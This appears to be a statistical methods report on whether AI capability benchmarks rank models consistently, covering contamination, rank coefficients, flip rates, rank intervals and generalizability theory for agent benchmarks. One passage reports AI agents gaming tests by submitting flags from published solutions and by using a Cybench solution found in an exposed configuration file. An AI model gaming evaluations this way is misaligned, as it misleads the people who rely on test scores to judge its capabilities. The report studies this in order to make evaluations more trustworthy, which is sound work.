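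Xiao and Cheng tested whether this method could detect cheating by adding models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the most heavily trained of these models fell 17 places in the ranking when the wording changed. A model trained on the paraphrases instead did not fall. Only the new questions exposed that kind of leak, so they are a better choice than reworded ones for an evaluator who suspects leaks.

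Rewording can also make questions harder, and the resulting drop in scores is easy to mistake for evidence of a leak. On HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the most sensible ending to a passage, paraphrasing lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points. Xiao and Cheng corrected for this by subtracting a clean model's drop from every other model's drop.

Leaks seem to have helped one model noticeably more than its peers in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. But all three involved large models, two of them from the same family, Alibaba's Qwen1.5, and a decision about the strongest models could depend on these exceptions. The 47 models date from the Llama 3 generation or earlier, and they were answering questions, not working as agents with internet access.

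Agents can find leaked answers during the test. In the *CTFusion* experiments, web search raised one agent's score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file left accessible by accident. By its count, cheating produced the successful solution in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs. That is too little to matter for most comparisons, but it could change the result of a close one if one model did most of the cheating.

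### Choosing the models

If the pool includes both very weak and very strong models, their rankings will agree closely across test variants almost automatically. In Lunardi and colleagues' pool, average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87% on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. Six of the 34 models scored at the level of guessing, and no sensible rewording of the questions would move them above the strongest models.

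Thirty-four models make 561 pairs. If a variant exactly reversed the order of the top seven and changed nothing else, 21 pairs would flip and τ would still be 0.93. An evaluator choosing among those seven would be badly misled, despite the excellent overall agreement.

This problem also appears in real comparisons. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, gave fifteen models nine published tests of persuasion. These are separate tests, not variants of one, so we should expect weaker agreement. Among the eight reliable tests, the average rank correlation was 0.35 for the ten mostly small models run locally and 0.00 for the five frontier models. Most tests ranked the smallest models near the bottom, but the order of the rest varied between tests, partly because some stronger models declined manipulative tasks.

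The top entries on a leaderboard may have no established order to preserve. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared neighbouring entries among the leaders on SWE-bench Verified and found too little evidence to separate any of the 29 pairs. Paul's result for SWE-bench could therefore establish a preserved order only between models that were further apart.

An evaluator should start with the models that the decision concerns and then add weaker and stronger ones. The practical question is whether the test variants rank the first group, whose capabilities are close, in the same order. The wider pool is mainly useful for catching a broken variant, such as one on which a tiny model beats a leading one. The report should give the two results separately, because a single average would hide the difference between them.

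Dementaviciute and colleagues follow earlier advice to use at least ten models, since correlations from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are included. There may be fewer than ten serious rivals at the frontier. If so, it is better to run more questions on the few closely matched pairs than to add weak models and report a reassuring correlation.

Models from one family are not independent observations either. They often share training data, and therefore the same leaks and sensitivity to wording. A pool with four sizes of model from each of three developers has 66 pairs, but 18 of them compare two sizes from the same developer, whose order is usually predictable. If one developer's training makes its models bad at open answers, all four may drop together, producing many flips with a single cause. Likewise, Honarvar and colleagues' thirteen configurations came from only nine models,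 four of which they entered a second time at a higher reasoning setting.

Model families are still useful because their expected order is known in advance. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) took eleven models from four families and looked for questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger model from the same family got wrong. Many such reversals suggest a problem with the questions. They used several families so that the quirks of one would not dominate. But the three additional models they used to check their method were base versions of Qwen2.5, closely related to models already in the pool, so the check is less independent than it sounds.

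### Fixing the choices before seeing results

With enough variants, some models will almost certainly swap places. If two closely ranked models have a 20% chance of swapping by luck on each variant, the chance of at least one swap in ten independent variants is 89%. Someone can therefore make the test look good or bad by choosing which variants to publish, and has just as much freedom in choosing the models.

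The evaluator should therefore record the following before the main run:

- each variant, whether it leaves the task intact, and what a flip would mean
- the full pool of models, and the close pairs on which the decision depends
- the number of questions and repeated runs
- how to score refusals, unreadable answers and runs that exhaust their budget.

A small pilot helps with the third item. Dementaviciute and colleagues first ran five models on twenty items per test, including two models of similar ability, and used the variation in the results to decide how many items they needed. A pilot can also reveal that every model solves every task, while there is still time to replace the tasks.

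Keeping to the plan is harder when the results reveal a fault. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, reports that four of its seven groups of tests had stopped separating the leading systems. The maintainer kept the scores and equal weights that had been set in advance, because changing them after seeing the results would have invalidated the comparison. But some faults are too serious to leave alone. An audit of SWE-bench Verified found quality problems in more than a quarter of the tasks, and removing those tasks changed the rankings. The evaluator can then publish the ranking from the original plan, followed by the corrected one and the reason for each removal, so that readers can see how much the two differ.

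## Measuring agreement between orders and its uncertainty

The original test gives one order of models, and each variant gives another. A rank coefficient measures how closely two orders agree. But a small test can reverse the order of two similar models by chance, so the evaluator also needs to know how much disagreement to expect from a variant that measures the same thing.

### Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients

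Suppose the original test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and a variant ranks them A, C, B, D, E. Only B and C have swapped places.

Spearman's coefficient, ρ, depends on how far each model moved. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

B and C each moved one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Kendall's τ, the coefficient that Lunardi and colleagues used for their paraphrases, is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that flip. Five models make ten pairs. Nine keep their order and one flips, so τ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Both τ and ρ are 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

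Because Spearman's formula squares each model's change in rank, it penalises one long fall more than several short ones. If A falls from first place to last in the variant and the rest stay in order, four pairs flip, τ is 0.2 and ρ is 0. If the variant's order is C, B, A, E, D, four pairs also flip and τ is still 0.2, but no model has moved more than two places and ρ is 0.5. An evaluator who fears that a new answer format might ruin one model's score would therefore learn more from ρ. Kendall's τ is easier to interpret, because without ties the share of pairs that flipped is (1 − τ)/2, so a τ of 0.8 means that 10% of the pairs flipped.

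With few models, a high coefficient can easily arise by chance. Five models have 120 possible orders, and five of those have a τ of at least 0.8 with the original. An unrelated test would therefore do that well about 4% of the time. With three models, an unrelated test would match the original order perfectly one time in six.

### Giving more weight to the top

The coefficients would still be 0.9 and 0.8 if A and B, or D and E, had swapped instead of B and C. But only the swap of A and B would change which model a regulator identifies as the most advanced.

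Researchers who study search engines have the same problem, because users mostly look at the first few results. One solution is AP correlation, proposed by Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson. For each model below first place in the new order, it calculates the share of the models ranked above that model that also rank above it in the original order. It averages these shares and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. With five models, swapping the top two gives shares of 0, 1, 1 and 1, and a coefficient of 0.5. Swapping the bottom two gives shares of 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, and a coefficient of 0.875.

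Plain τ can also understate agreement. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) points out that two sets of scores often have quite a low τ even though they agree almost completely on the top elements. The index it proposes gives more weight to the top elements and handles ties.

*Weighting by Tying* (2023) reviews several other top-weighted measures. One replaces rank i with the score wⁱ, where w is a number between 0 and 1, and then calculates an ordinary correlation. How much the top counts depends heavily on w:

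| Swap | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Top two models | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Bottom two models | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The evaluator should therefore choose w before seeing the results. It may be simpler to report a plain coefficient and state separately whether the leading model stayed the same. Both are necessary because a full ranking can be reliable when its top position is not, as *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) found for HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests from Stanford. The paper concludes that, for HELM as it then stood, "discussing the top model is pointless".

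### Ties

Suppose the original test separates all five models, but B and C tie on the variant. Nine pairs keep their order, none flip and one is tied. The simplest version of Kendall's coefficient, τ-a, divides by all ten pairs and gives 0.9. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma leaves out tied pairs and gives 1. Kendall's τ-b divides by the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs in the two orders, here √(10 × 9), and gives 0.95.

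The choice of coefficient matters more when a test is too easy. If A, B, C and D all score 100% on the variant and E scores less, only four pairs remain untied, and all four keep their order. Gamma is still 1, while τ-b is 0.63 and τ-a is 0.4. Reporting only gamma would make the agreement look perfect, although the variant no longer separates the top four models. Since models now solve many public hacking tasks completely, a report should state the number of tied pairs as well as the coefficient.

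### Flip rates for close pairs

An overall coefficient can hide how often models with close scores switch order. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) therefore calculated how often a pair of models keeps its order at different score gaps. They took published results for hundreds of models, picked subsets of 10 to 1,000 questions from large benchmarks, and checked whether each subset put pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark.

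On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions, no method of selecting ten questions ranked models two points apart correctly more than 65% of the time. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. With 500 questions, even random selection was right more than 90% of the time.

Yauney and colleagues summarise each subset of questions by the smallest score gap at which at least 80% of model pairs keep their order. By this standard, 51% of the pairs of models with eight billion parameters were unlikely to keep the same order with only 25 questions. Evaluators often needed as many as 250 questions to rank fairly similar models consistently.

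### How chance alone makes flips

Suppose model A would solve 62% of all the questions that a test might have asked, and model B would solve 58%. Each model answers its own random set of 100. The standard error of a score, a measure of how far it typically lands from the true rate, is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true rate and n is the number of questions. This is about 4.9 points for each model. For the difference between two independent scores, the errors combine to √(4.9² + 4.9²), or about 6.9 points. A's true lead of 4 points is only 0.58 of that, so B comes out ahead about 28% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. With 1,000 questions per model, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.2 points and B comes out ahead about 3% of the time.

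A rank-preservation check compares two results, and either could put the models in the wrong order. If the original test and the variant each use 100 fresh questions per model, each has a 28% chance of misordering models A and B, so the chance that they disagree is 2 × 0.28 × 0.72, or about 40%. This is true even if the variant measures exactly the same skill at the same difficulty. With 1,000 questions per model, the chance of disagreement is still about 7%.

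Typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40 to 60%, according to work by Solomon Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

One way to make this mistake is to treat related questions as independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard errors for several tests using results from Anthropic's models. DROP asks many reading-comprehension questions about each passage, and accounting for the shared passages tripled its standard error. The standard error nearly doubled for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics problems in several languages.

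Rewordings of the same question are related in the same way. Five rewordings each of 100 questions make 500 prompts, but they contain much less information than 500 separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* accounts for this by resampling whole questions, each with all its rewordings, when it estimates the error.

### Giving both models the same questions

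Some of this noise disappears if both models answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. The standard error of the difference, in Miller's paired version, is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores from question to question. With an r of 0.5, the standard error in the example above falls from 6.9 to 4.9 points. The chance that B comes out ahead falls from 28% to 21% with 100 questions, and from 3% to 0.5% with 1,000.

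An r of 0.5 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the standard error of a paired difference was about equal to that of a single model's score, which is what the formula gives when r is 0.5. Anyone who has only the published scores can therefore use a single model's standard error to approximate that of the difference, although Wang did not adjust for related questions.

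Models also give different answers when they attempt the same question again, so averaging several attempts helps. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. This is the smallest gap that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level:

| Comparison | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points |
| Paired | 8 points |
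| Paired, averaging many attempts | 2–4 points |

Repeated attempts cannot remove the noise that comes from using these 164 problems instead of others. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly over the questions, two attempts per question reduce the variance of a score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, is a poor substitute. The model then gives the same answer every time, but a question it used to get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right. In Miller's true-or-false example, this triples the variance between questions.

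Agent tests often have few tasks because each is expensive to build and run. Wang considers the argument that having few tasks is acceptable when nobody could solve them by guessing. Solving even one important open problem would be convincing. But when two models each succeed on some tasks and fail on others, ranking them requires as many tasks as any other comparison.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

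Leaderboards usually give each model a single rank with no sign of how certain it is. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) gives each model a range of ranks instead. To find a model's range, it compares the model with every other model on the same questions and counts how many are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. For example, if one of 15 models has 3 that are significantly better and 8 that are significantly worse, its range is 4th to 7th.

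With so many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, so the method requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The number to allow for depends on how the evaluator will use the result. A range for one model chosen in advance only has to allow for that model's 14 comparisons. If the evaluator instead chooses a model after seeing the results, such as the one that came first, the ranges must hold for all 15 models at once. They must then allow for 210 one-sided tests, which makes them wider.

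The ranges also depend on what the evaluator treats as a sample. Neuhof and Benjamini used 15 models' answers to 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with 100 versions of the prompt. When they counted all 570,000 answers from each model as separate observations, the ranks were clear, but that analysis supports conclusions only about those exact questions and prompts. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of the subjects that the test might have covered, the ranges overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. Treating the prompts as the sample made the ranks clear again, even with only 57 prompts. For these models, changing the subjects would change the order more than changing the prompts would.

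In virology, one of MMLU's 57 subjects, almost no model was significantly better than another. A test of 100 questions could easily miss a gap of several points, so Neuhof and Benjamini go too far in describing the models as almost equivalent there. It would be safer to say that MMLU's virology questions cannot rank these models.

A difference can also be statistically clear but too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini required a lead of more than two points before counting one model as better, the ranges overlapped however they defined the sample.

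Another common way to get a range is the bootstrap, in which the evaluator repeatedly draws new sets of questions from the original set, with replacement, and ranks the models on each. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) simulated cases where some models were truly equal. The bootstrap ranges included the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges based on pairwise tests. This is a serious weakness because some frontier models may well be truly equal.

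The same paper extends the method to predict where a model would rank on a new task, assuming the new task comes from the same source as the old ones. An evaluator who allows a 5% chance of error for the ranks within each task needs at least 39 tasks to get a useful range with 90% confidence. With six biology tests, the highest possible confidence is about 66%.

### The most agreement that noise allows

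If two small sets of questions from the same test would often rank the models differently, a variant of that size should not be expected to agree perfectly with the original. Noise limits the expected agreement, so the evaluator should compare the result with that limit instead of with 1. In the example of models A and B, two equivalent tests with 100 questions each would agree on their order 60% of the time, so the average τ for that pair would be only about 0.19. With 1,000 questions each, it would be about 0.87.

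Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, estimated this ceiling by subsampling. BenchBrowser is a search tool that finds questions on a given subject or skill in a collection of about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. For skills that already had a dedicated benchmark, Diddee and colleagues tested whether eight models ranked the same way on the questions that the tool found. They calculated three versions of τ, each averaged over 50 random draws:

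- the observed agreement, between the order on the questions found and the order on an equally large random sample from the dedicated benchmark
- the ceiling, between the order on the whole dedicated benchmark and the order on a random sample of it
- the repeatability, between the orders on two random samples from the dedicated benchmark.

They then subtracted the observed agreement from the ceiling. An observed τ of 0.65 is nearly as high as it could be if the ceiling is 0.70, but if the ceiling is 0.95, it suggests that the two sets of questions measure different things.

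Repeatability is arguably the better standard for judging the observed agreement, because both compare two small samples. The ceiling compares a small sample with the whole benchmark, which contains that sample, so it tends to be higher. Repeatability and the ceiling were close for most of the skills, so the choice between them would rarely change the conclusion.

The observed agreement was near the ceiling for some skills but far below it for others, and in some cases the order was partly reversed. Models at the top of a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom on passage-completion questions about the same subject. After reading the questions, Diddee and colleagues attributed such reversals to differences in scoring and in how each benchmark's designers understood the skill.

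An evaluator with a single variant can make the same check by splitting the original test into random halves, ranking the models on each, and repeating this many times. The variant should have about as many questions as each half. The result counts against the test only if the variant and the original agree less than the halves do. If the halves disagree badly, the evaluator needs more questions before running any variant.

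*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a related check that treats two samples from the same model as if they came from different models. A sound method should find no difference between them. The earlier method it builds on also included positive controls, which use cases with a known difference to test whether the method can detect it.

### Comparing a new model with a reference model

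Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model is no more capable than a reference model known to be safe. The new model solves 41 of 100 hacking tasks and the reference solves 45 of 100. The developer has agreed in advance to accept a true difference of up to 5 points in the new model's favour. (The EU code does not put a number on its "negligible" margin.)

The observed difference is −4 points. If each model had its own random set of tasks, the standard error is

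√(0.41 × 0.59/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100) = 0.070,

or 7.0 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the true difference is −4 + 1.645 × 7.0, or about +7.5 points. This is above the margin of 5, so the data do not establish that the new model is within it, even though it scored lower than the reference.

Pairing could change the conclusion. If both models attempted the same 100 tasks, the bound depends on how much their successes overlap:

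| | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve | 31 | 20 |
| Only the new model solves | 10 | 21 |
| Only the reference solves | 14 | 25 |
| Neither solves | 45 | 34 |
| Upper bound on the difference | +4.0 | +7.1 |

The scores are 41 and 45 in both columns, but the new model is within the margin only with the large overlap. With the small overlap, it also solves 21 tasks that the reference cannot, which is a reason to look at those tasks individually.

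If the exemption required only that the new model not score significantly higher than the reference, a smaller test would make it easier for a dangerous model to pass. Suppose each model attempts 20 tasks, and the new model solves 11 and the reference 9. The new model is ahead by 10 percentage points, but the difference is far from significant, so a developer could report "no significant difference" and claim the exemption. Requiring the upper bound on the difference to be below the margin instead encourages larger tests, because a small test gives a wide interval and therefore a high upper bound.

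The stricter rule requires many more tasks, however. If the two models were truly equal and solved about 45% of tasks, a test with 100 unpaired tasks per model would clear the new model only about 18% of the time. Clearing it 80% of the time would take about 1,200 tasks per model, or about 600 with pairing and a correlation of 0.5. Averaging repeated attempts would reduce these numbers. A wider margin would too, but someone would have to argue that the larger increase in capability is harmless.

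### SafetyRepro and the choice of settings

Some flips occur even when the questions stay the same. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) kept the questions fixed and varied only the settings that an evaluator chooses before running a test. It compared three openly available chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) on five alignment benchmarks, which mostly measure how a model tends to behave. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test social bias, ToxiGen tests how models handle implicit hate speech, and XSTest tests whether a model refuses harmless requests.

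Li and colleagues varied four settings:

- the prompt template (four versions)
- the randomness of the answers (three levels)
- the number of worked examples in the prompt (zero, three or five)
- the scoring method, which either read the model's written answer or compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

Some combinations were impossible, which left 48 for each of four benchmarks and 12 for CrowS-Pairs. With three models, this made 612 cells, each containing one score.

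For models A and B, let N₊ be the number of combinations in which A scores higher, N₋ the number in which B does, and |C| the total, including ties. The flip rate is

min(N₊, N₋) / |C|.

This is the share of combinations that go against the majority. It is 0 if one model never scores higher than the other, and it cannot exceed 0.5.

| Benchmark | Highest flip rate for any pair | Orders that occurred, out of 6 | Average τ between combinations |
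|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 5 | 0.05 |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 4 | 0.14 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 5 | 0.13 |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 6 | 0.16 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | 3 | 0.63 |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 combinations of settings put one pair of models in the opposite order from the majority. On XSTest, an evaluator could obtain any order of the three models by choosing the settings. Lunardi and colleagues found much closer agreement, but they changed only the wording, and their models differed more in ability.

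Part of the instability comes from mixing measurements of two different tasks, writing an answer and assigning probabilities to a list of answers. On TruthfulQA, the highest flip rate was 36.1% among combinations that scored written answers and zero among those that compared probabilities. But on ToxiGen and XSTest, the rate for written answers alone was slightly higher than the overall rate, so the scoring method does not explain the flips there.

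Li and colleagues also removed the highest level of randomness and a template that asks for step-by-step reasoning, the settings with the weakest basis in common practice. Without them, the TruthfulQA figure fell to 40.7%, and XSTest produced five orders instead of six, because the sixth had depended on the high randomness.

The study also used only one sample of about 295 questions per benchmark, and its flip rate counts any difference in score, even one of a single question. The researchers compressed the models to fit on consumer hardware, although running them uncompressed left the order unchanged in 17 of 18 comparisons. They also chose the settings themselves, so the flip rates do not measure how often two real laboratories would disagree.

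Larger models' scores may also vary less on some of these tests. In a follow-up with four basic combinations, the gap between Qwen's highest and lowest XSTest scores shrank from 34.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model to 6.8 for the 32-billion-parameter one. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew from 49.4 to 63.1 points. Yi's gap also shrank on XSTest and grew on TruthfulQA. These gaps measure the spread of scores, so they don't show whether the order became more stable.

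Errors in the testing software can matter as much as deliberate choices. An audit found that an earlier version of the code had cut off the end of long prompts, sometimes removing the question. After Li and colleagues fixed this and seven other faults, one score changed by 51 points.

An evaluator with a stake in the result can influence it through the choice of settings, as with the choice of variants. A developer could choose a combination of settings in which its new model leads, to advertise it, or one in which the model scores below the reference, to seek an exemption from scrutiny. Each setting might look reasonable on its own, and a reader who saw only one result would have no reason for suspicion.

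Li and colleagues propose a disclosure card that lists the settings, the range of scores under nearby settings and whatever the evaluator did not vary. They acknowledge that a developer could still game the card by choosing which nearby settings to include. Fixing the settings in advance only partly prevents this, because a developer may already know from internal tests which ones suit its model. A safer approach is for someone without a stake in the result to choose the combinations of settings, and for the report to state how many of them each model led in.

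## Finding out whether tasks or scaffolds change the order

When a variant causes more flips than chance would explain, the evaluator needs to find out why. In agent tests, the most likely causes are the tasks and the scaffold. Adding more tasks will steady the ranking if the order of the models varies from task to task, but it will hardly help if the order depends on the scaffold. In that case, the evaluator has to run the models in other scaffolds.

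Generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement, can separate these causes. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set it out in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and Robert Brennan extended it in a 2001 textbook. It divides the error in a score by source, whereas older test theory divided a score into a true score and a single error term. For example, a pupil's essay mark depends on how hard the topic is, how strict the marker is, and how much the pupil happens to know about that topic.

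Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, uses a Californian science assessment to show why the source matters. Pupils did five practical tasks, and three raters marked each one. The raters ranked the pupils almost identically, but different pupils did well on different tasks. The 15 marks per pupil gave a ranking with a reliability of 0.73. Brennan projected that ten tasks with one rater each would raise this to 0.82, with only ten marks per pupil.

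### Splitting the scores by source

Suppose three models attempt the same tasks in three scaffolds, with these scores out of 100:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64 | 60 | 56 | 60 |
| Model B | 66 | 44 | 40 | 50 |
| Model C | 50 | 46 | 24 | 40 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

Scores in scaffold 1 are 10 points above the overall average. Like any error that all the models share, this benefit changes their scores but not their order. A task that is harder for every model likewise lowers their scores without changing the order.

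The flips occur because scaffolds suit some models better than others. Model A averages 60 and scaffold 1 adds 10, so we would expect A to score 70 there, but it scores 64. We would expect B to score 60, but it scores 66, so it beats A despite being weaker on average. C beats B in scaffold 2 for the same reason. Statisticians call this gap between expected and actual scores an interaction, and it affects both the order of the models and the level of their scores. A task that favours one model has the same effect.

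The shared benefit cancels out only if every model uses the same scaffolds and tasks. If a leaderboard listed A's score from scaffold 3 and B's from scaffold 1, B would appear to lead by ten points, even though it trails by ten on average.

The evaluator compares the sources by estimating a variance for each. The leftovers are 6, −6 or 0 points, and their squares add up to 216. A table with three rows and three columns has four independent leftovers, so their variance is 216/4 = 54. The model averages of 60, 50 and 40 have a variance of 100. Each average includes leftovers from three scaffolds, which account for 54/3 = 18 of that, so the variance between models is 82. The same calculation gives 82 for the scaffolds.

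If the evaluator tests in only one scaffold, the reliability of the ranking is 82/(82 + 54) = 0.60. The reliability of the scores is 82/(82 + 82 + 54) = 0.38, because the choice of scaffold also counts as error. Three models and three scaffolds are far too few for dependable estimates, but the same arithmetic applies to larger studies.

### Reliability for relative and absolute decisions

A real test also has many tasks, which brings more sources of variation. Let V_M be the variance between models, t the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds, with every model attempting every task in every scaffold. The error then has these parts:

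| Source | Error in a relative decision | Error in an absolute decision |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks are harder for every model | none | V_T/t |
| Some scaffolds are better for every model | none | V_S/s |
| Some tasks suit certain scaffolds | none | V_TS/(ts) |
| Some tasks suit certain models | V_MT/t | V_MT/t |
| Some scaffolds suit certain models | V_MS/s | V_MS/s |
| Everything else, including luck | V_E/(ts) | V_E/(ts) |

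In either case,

reliability = V_M / (V_M + total error).

The relative version is the generalizability coefficient, and the absolute version is the dependability coefficient. The generalizability coefficient is roughly the expected correlation between the results of two tests of the same size, each with its own randomly chosen tasks and scaffolds.

As an illustration, let the variances be 1 for models, 2 for model-by-task, 0.5 for model-by-scaffold and 3.29 for everything else. These are on the log-odds scale, which suits results that are either pass or fail. The last figure, π²/3, is the variance that the usual statistical model assigns to a single pass-or-fail result. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability of the ranking is

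1 / (1 + 2/50 + 0.5/1 + 3.29/50) = 0.62.

For absolute decisions, suppose also that the variance is 5 for tasks, 0.5 for scaffolds and 1 for task-by-scaffold. The options compare as follows:

| Design | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one scaffold | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 200 tasks, one scaffold | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Endless tasks, one scaffold | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 50 tasks, four scaffolds | 0.85 | 0.71 |

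Testing a model on 200 tasks in one scaffold takes 200 runs, as does testing it on 50 tasks in each of four scaffolds, but only the four-scaffold design improves the ranking much. If the results are normally distributed, two separate tests with a reliability of 0.62 would rank a random pair of models in opposite orders 29% of the time, compared with 18% at a reliability of 0.85.

All this assumes that the evaluator wants a ranking that holds in other scaffolds. If only one scaffold matters, a model's advantage in that scaffold is part of what they want to measure. The model-by-scaffold variance then counts as signal rather than error, and the same 50 tasks give a reliability of 1.5/1.606 = 0.93. Standardising a test makes its results more repeatable but can make them a worse guide to anything outside the standard conditions. Brennan, drawing on work by Michael Kane, calls this the reliability–validity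 paradox.

For threshold decisions, Brennan gives a version of the absolute coefficient that replaces V_M with V_M plus the squared distance between the average score and the threshold. If the average model is one unit from the threshold, 50 tasks in one scaffold have a reliability of 0.62 instead of 0.45, because most models are clearly on one side. This is an average over all the models, so it doesn't show that the decision is reliable for a new model close to the threshold.

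### Hardy and colleagues' study of agent benchmarks

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 30,859 runs on 22 agent benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks, with 29,923 of the runs, came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that tests agents under standard conditions. These nine covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds, with each reasoning setting counted as a separate model. The other thirteen benchmarks came from the Harbor Index, which contains a few difficult tasks from each of many benchmarks. The paper's statistical model belongs to the same family as Rasch models, which place ability and difficulty on one scale.

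For each of the nine, the researchers estimated how reliably the benchmark ranks complete systems, each consisting of one model in one scaffold, and how reliably it ranks the models themselves:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Systems | Models | Models, with endless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| AssistantBench | Long web searches | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
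| GAIA | General assistance | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

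The figures for systems and models come from the same runs, but they differ because a good scaffold counts as a strength of a system and as a source of error when ranking models. Someone who reads a leaderboard of systems as a ranking of models could therefore be badly wrong, even if the leaderboard is very repeatable.

More tasks would not solve the problem, because even an unlimited number would raise the reliability for models by less than 0.10 on every benchmark. CORE-Bench Hard ranks models far more reliably than Online-Mind2Web, even though it has only 45 tasks and Online-Mind2Web has 300.

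Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the ranking if both ran the same models on the same tasks. This agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% intervals run from 0.004 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard.

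A scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without changing its total score. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of CORE-Bench, also found that the same model solved different tasks in different scaffolds. A model may therefore get similar totals in two scaffolds but complete a particularly dangerous task in only one of them.

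### Combining benchmarks

Ranking models across many kinds of task adds another source of error, because a benchmark can favour certain models whatever tasks it includes. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes how to treat this as another interaction in the relative coefficient, with six benchmarks as an example. Hardy and colleagues estimated that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine Princeton benchmarks, instead of taking them from one, would raise the reliability of such a ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

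Running fewer tasks can also save money. The full set of benchmarks cost more than $47,000 to run, but about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of 0.71. As a check, the researchers drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, 500 times. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, but only 83% of them had the same leading model. With 30 tasks per benchmark, 99% did.

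The combined estimates also agreed with four outside benchmarks better than simple average scores did, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.79 versus 0.46. However, each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and the improvement on each benchmark alone could be due to chance.

The calculation counts a model's particular strength on one benchmark as error, which is another reason to rank models separately for each dangerous capability. Combining several virology tests would make the virology ranking more stable, but adding hacking tests could hide the strength of a model that is good only at virology.

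### Why absolute scores are less reliable

In an appendix, Hardy and colleagues compared the reliability of absolute scores and rankings on the nine Princeton benchmarks. Absolute scores were less reliable on every one. Under the formula they cannot be more reliable, because absolute error includes all the relative error, so the important result is the size of the gap. On several benchmarks, the reliability of absolute scores stayed near zero even as adding tasks made the rankings more reliable.

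The researchers conclude that these benchmarks contain too little signal for reliable absolute scoring. A score from one of them would therefore be a poor basis for deciding whether a model passes a capability threshold, unless the threshold specified the scaffold and tasks. The appendix uses a different statistical model from the main analysis, so subtracting its figures from those in the table above would be unwise.

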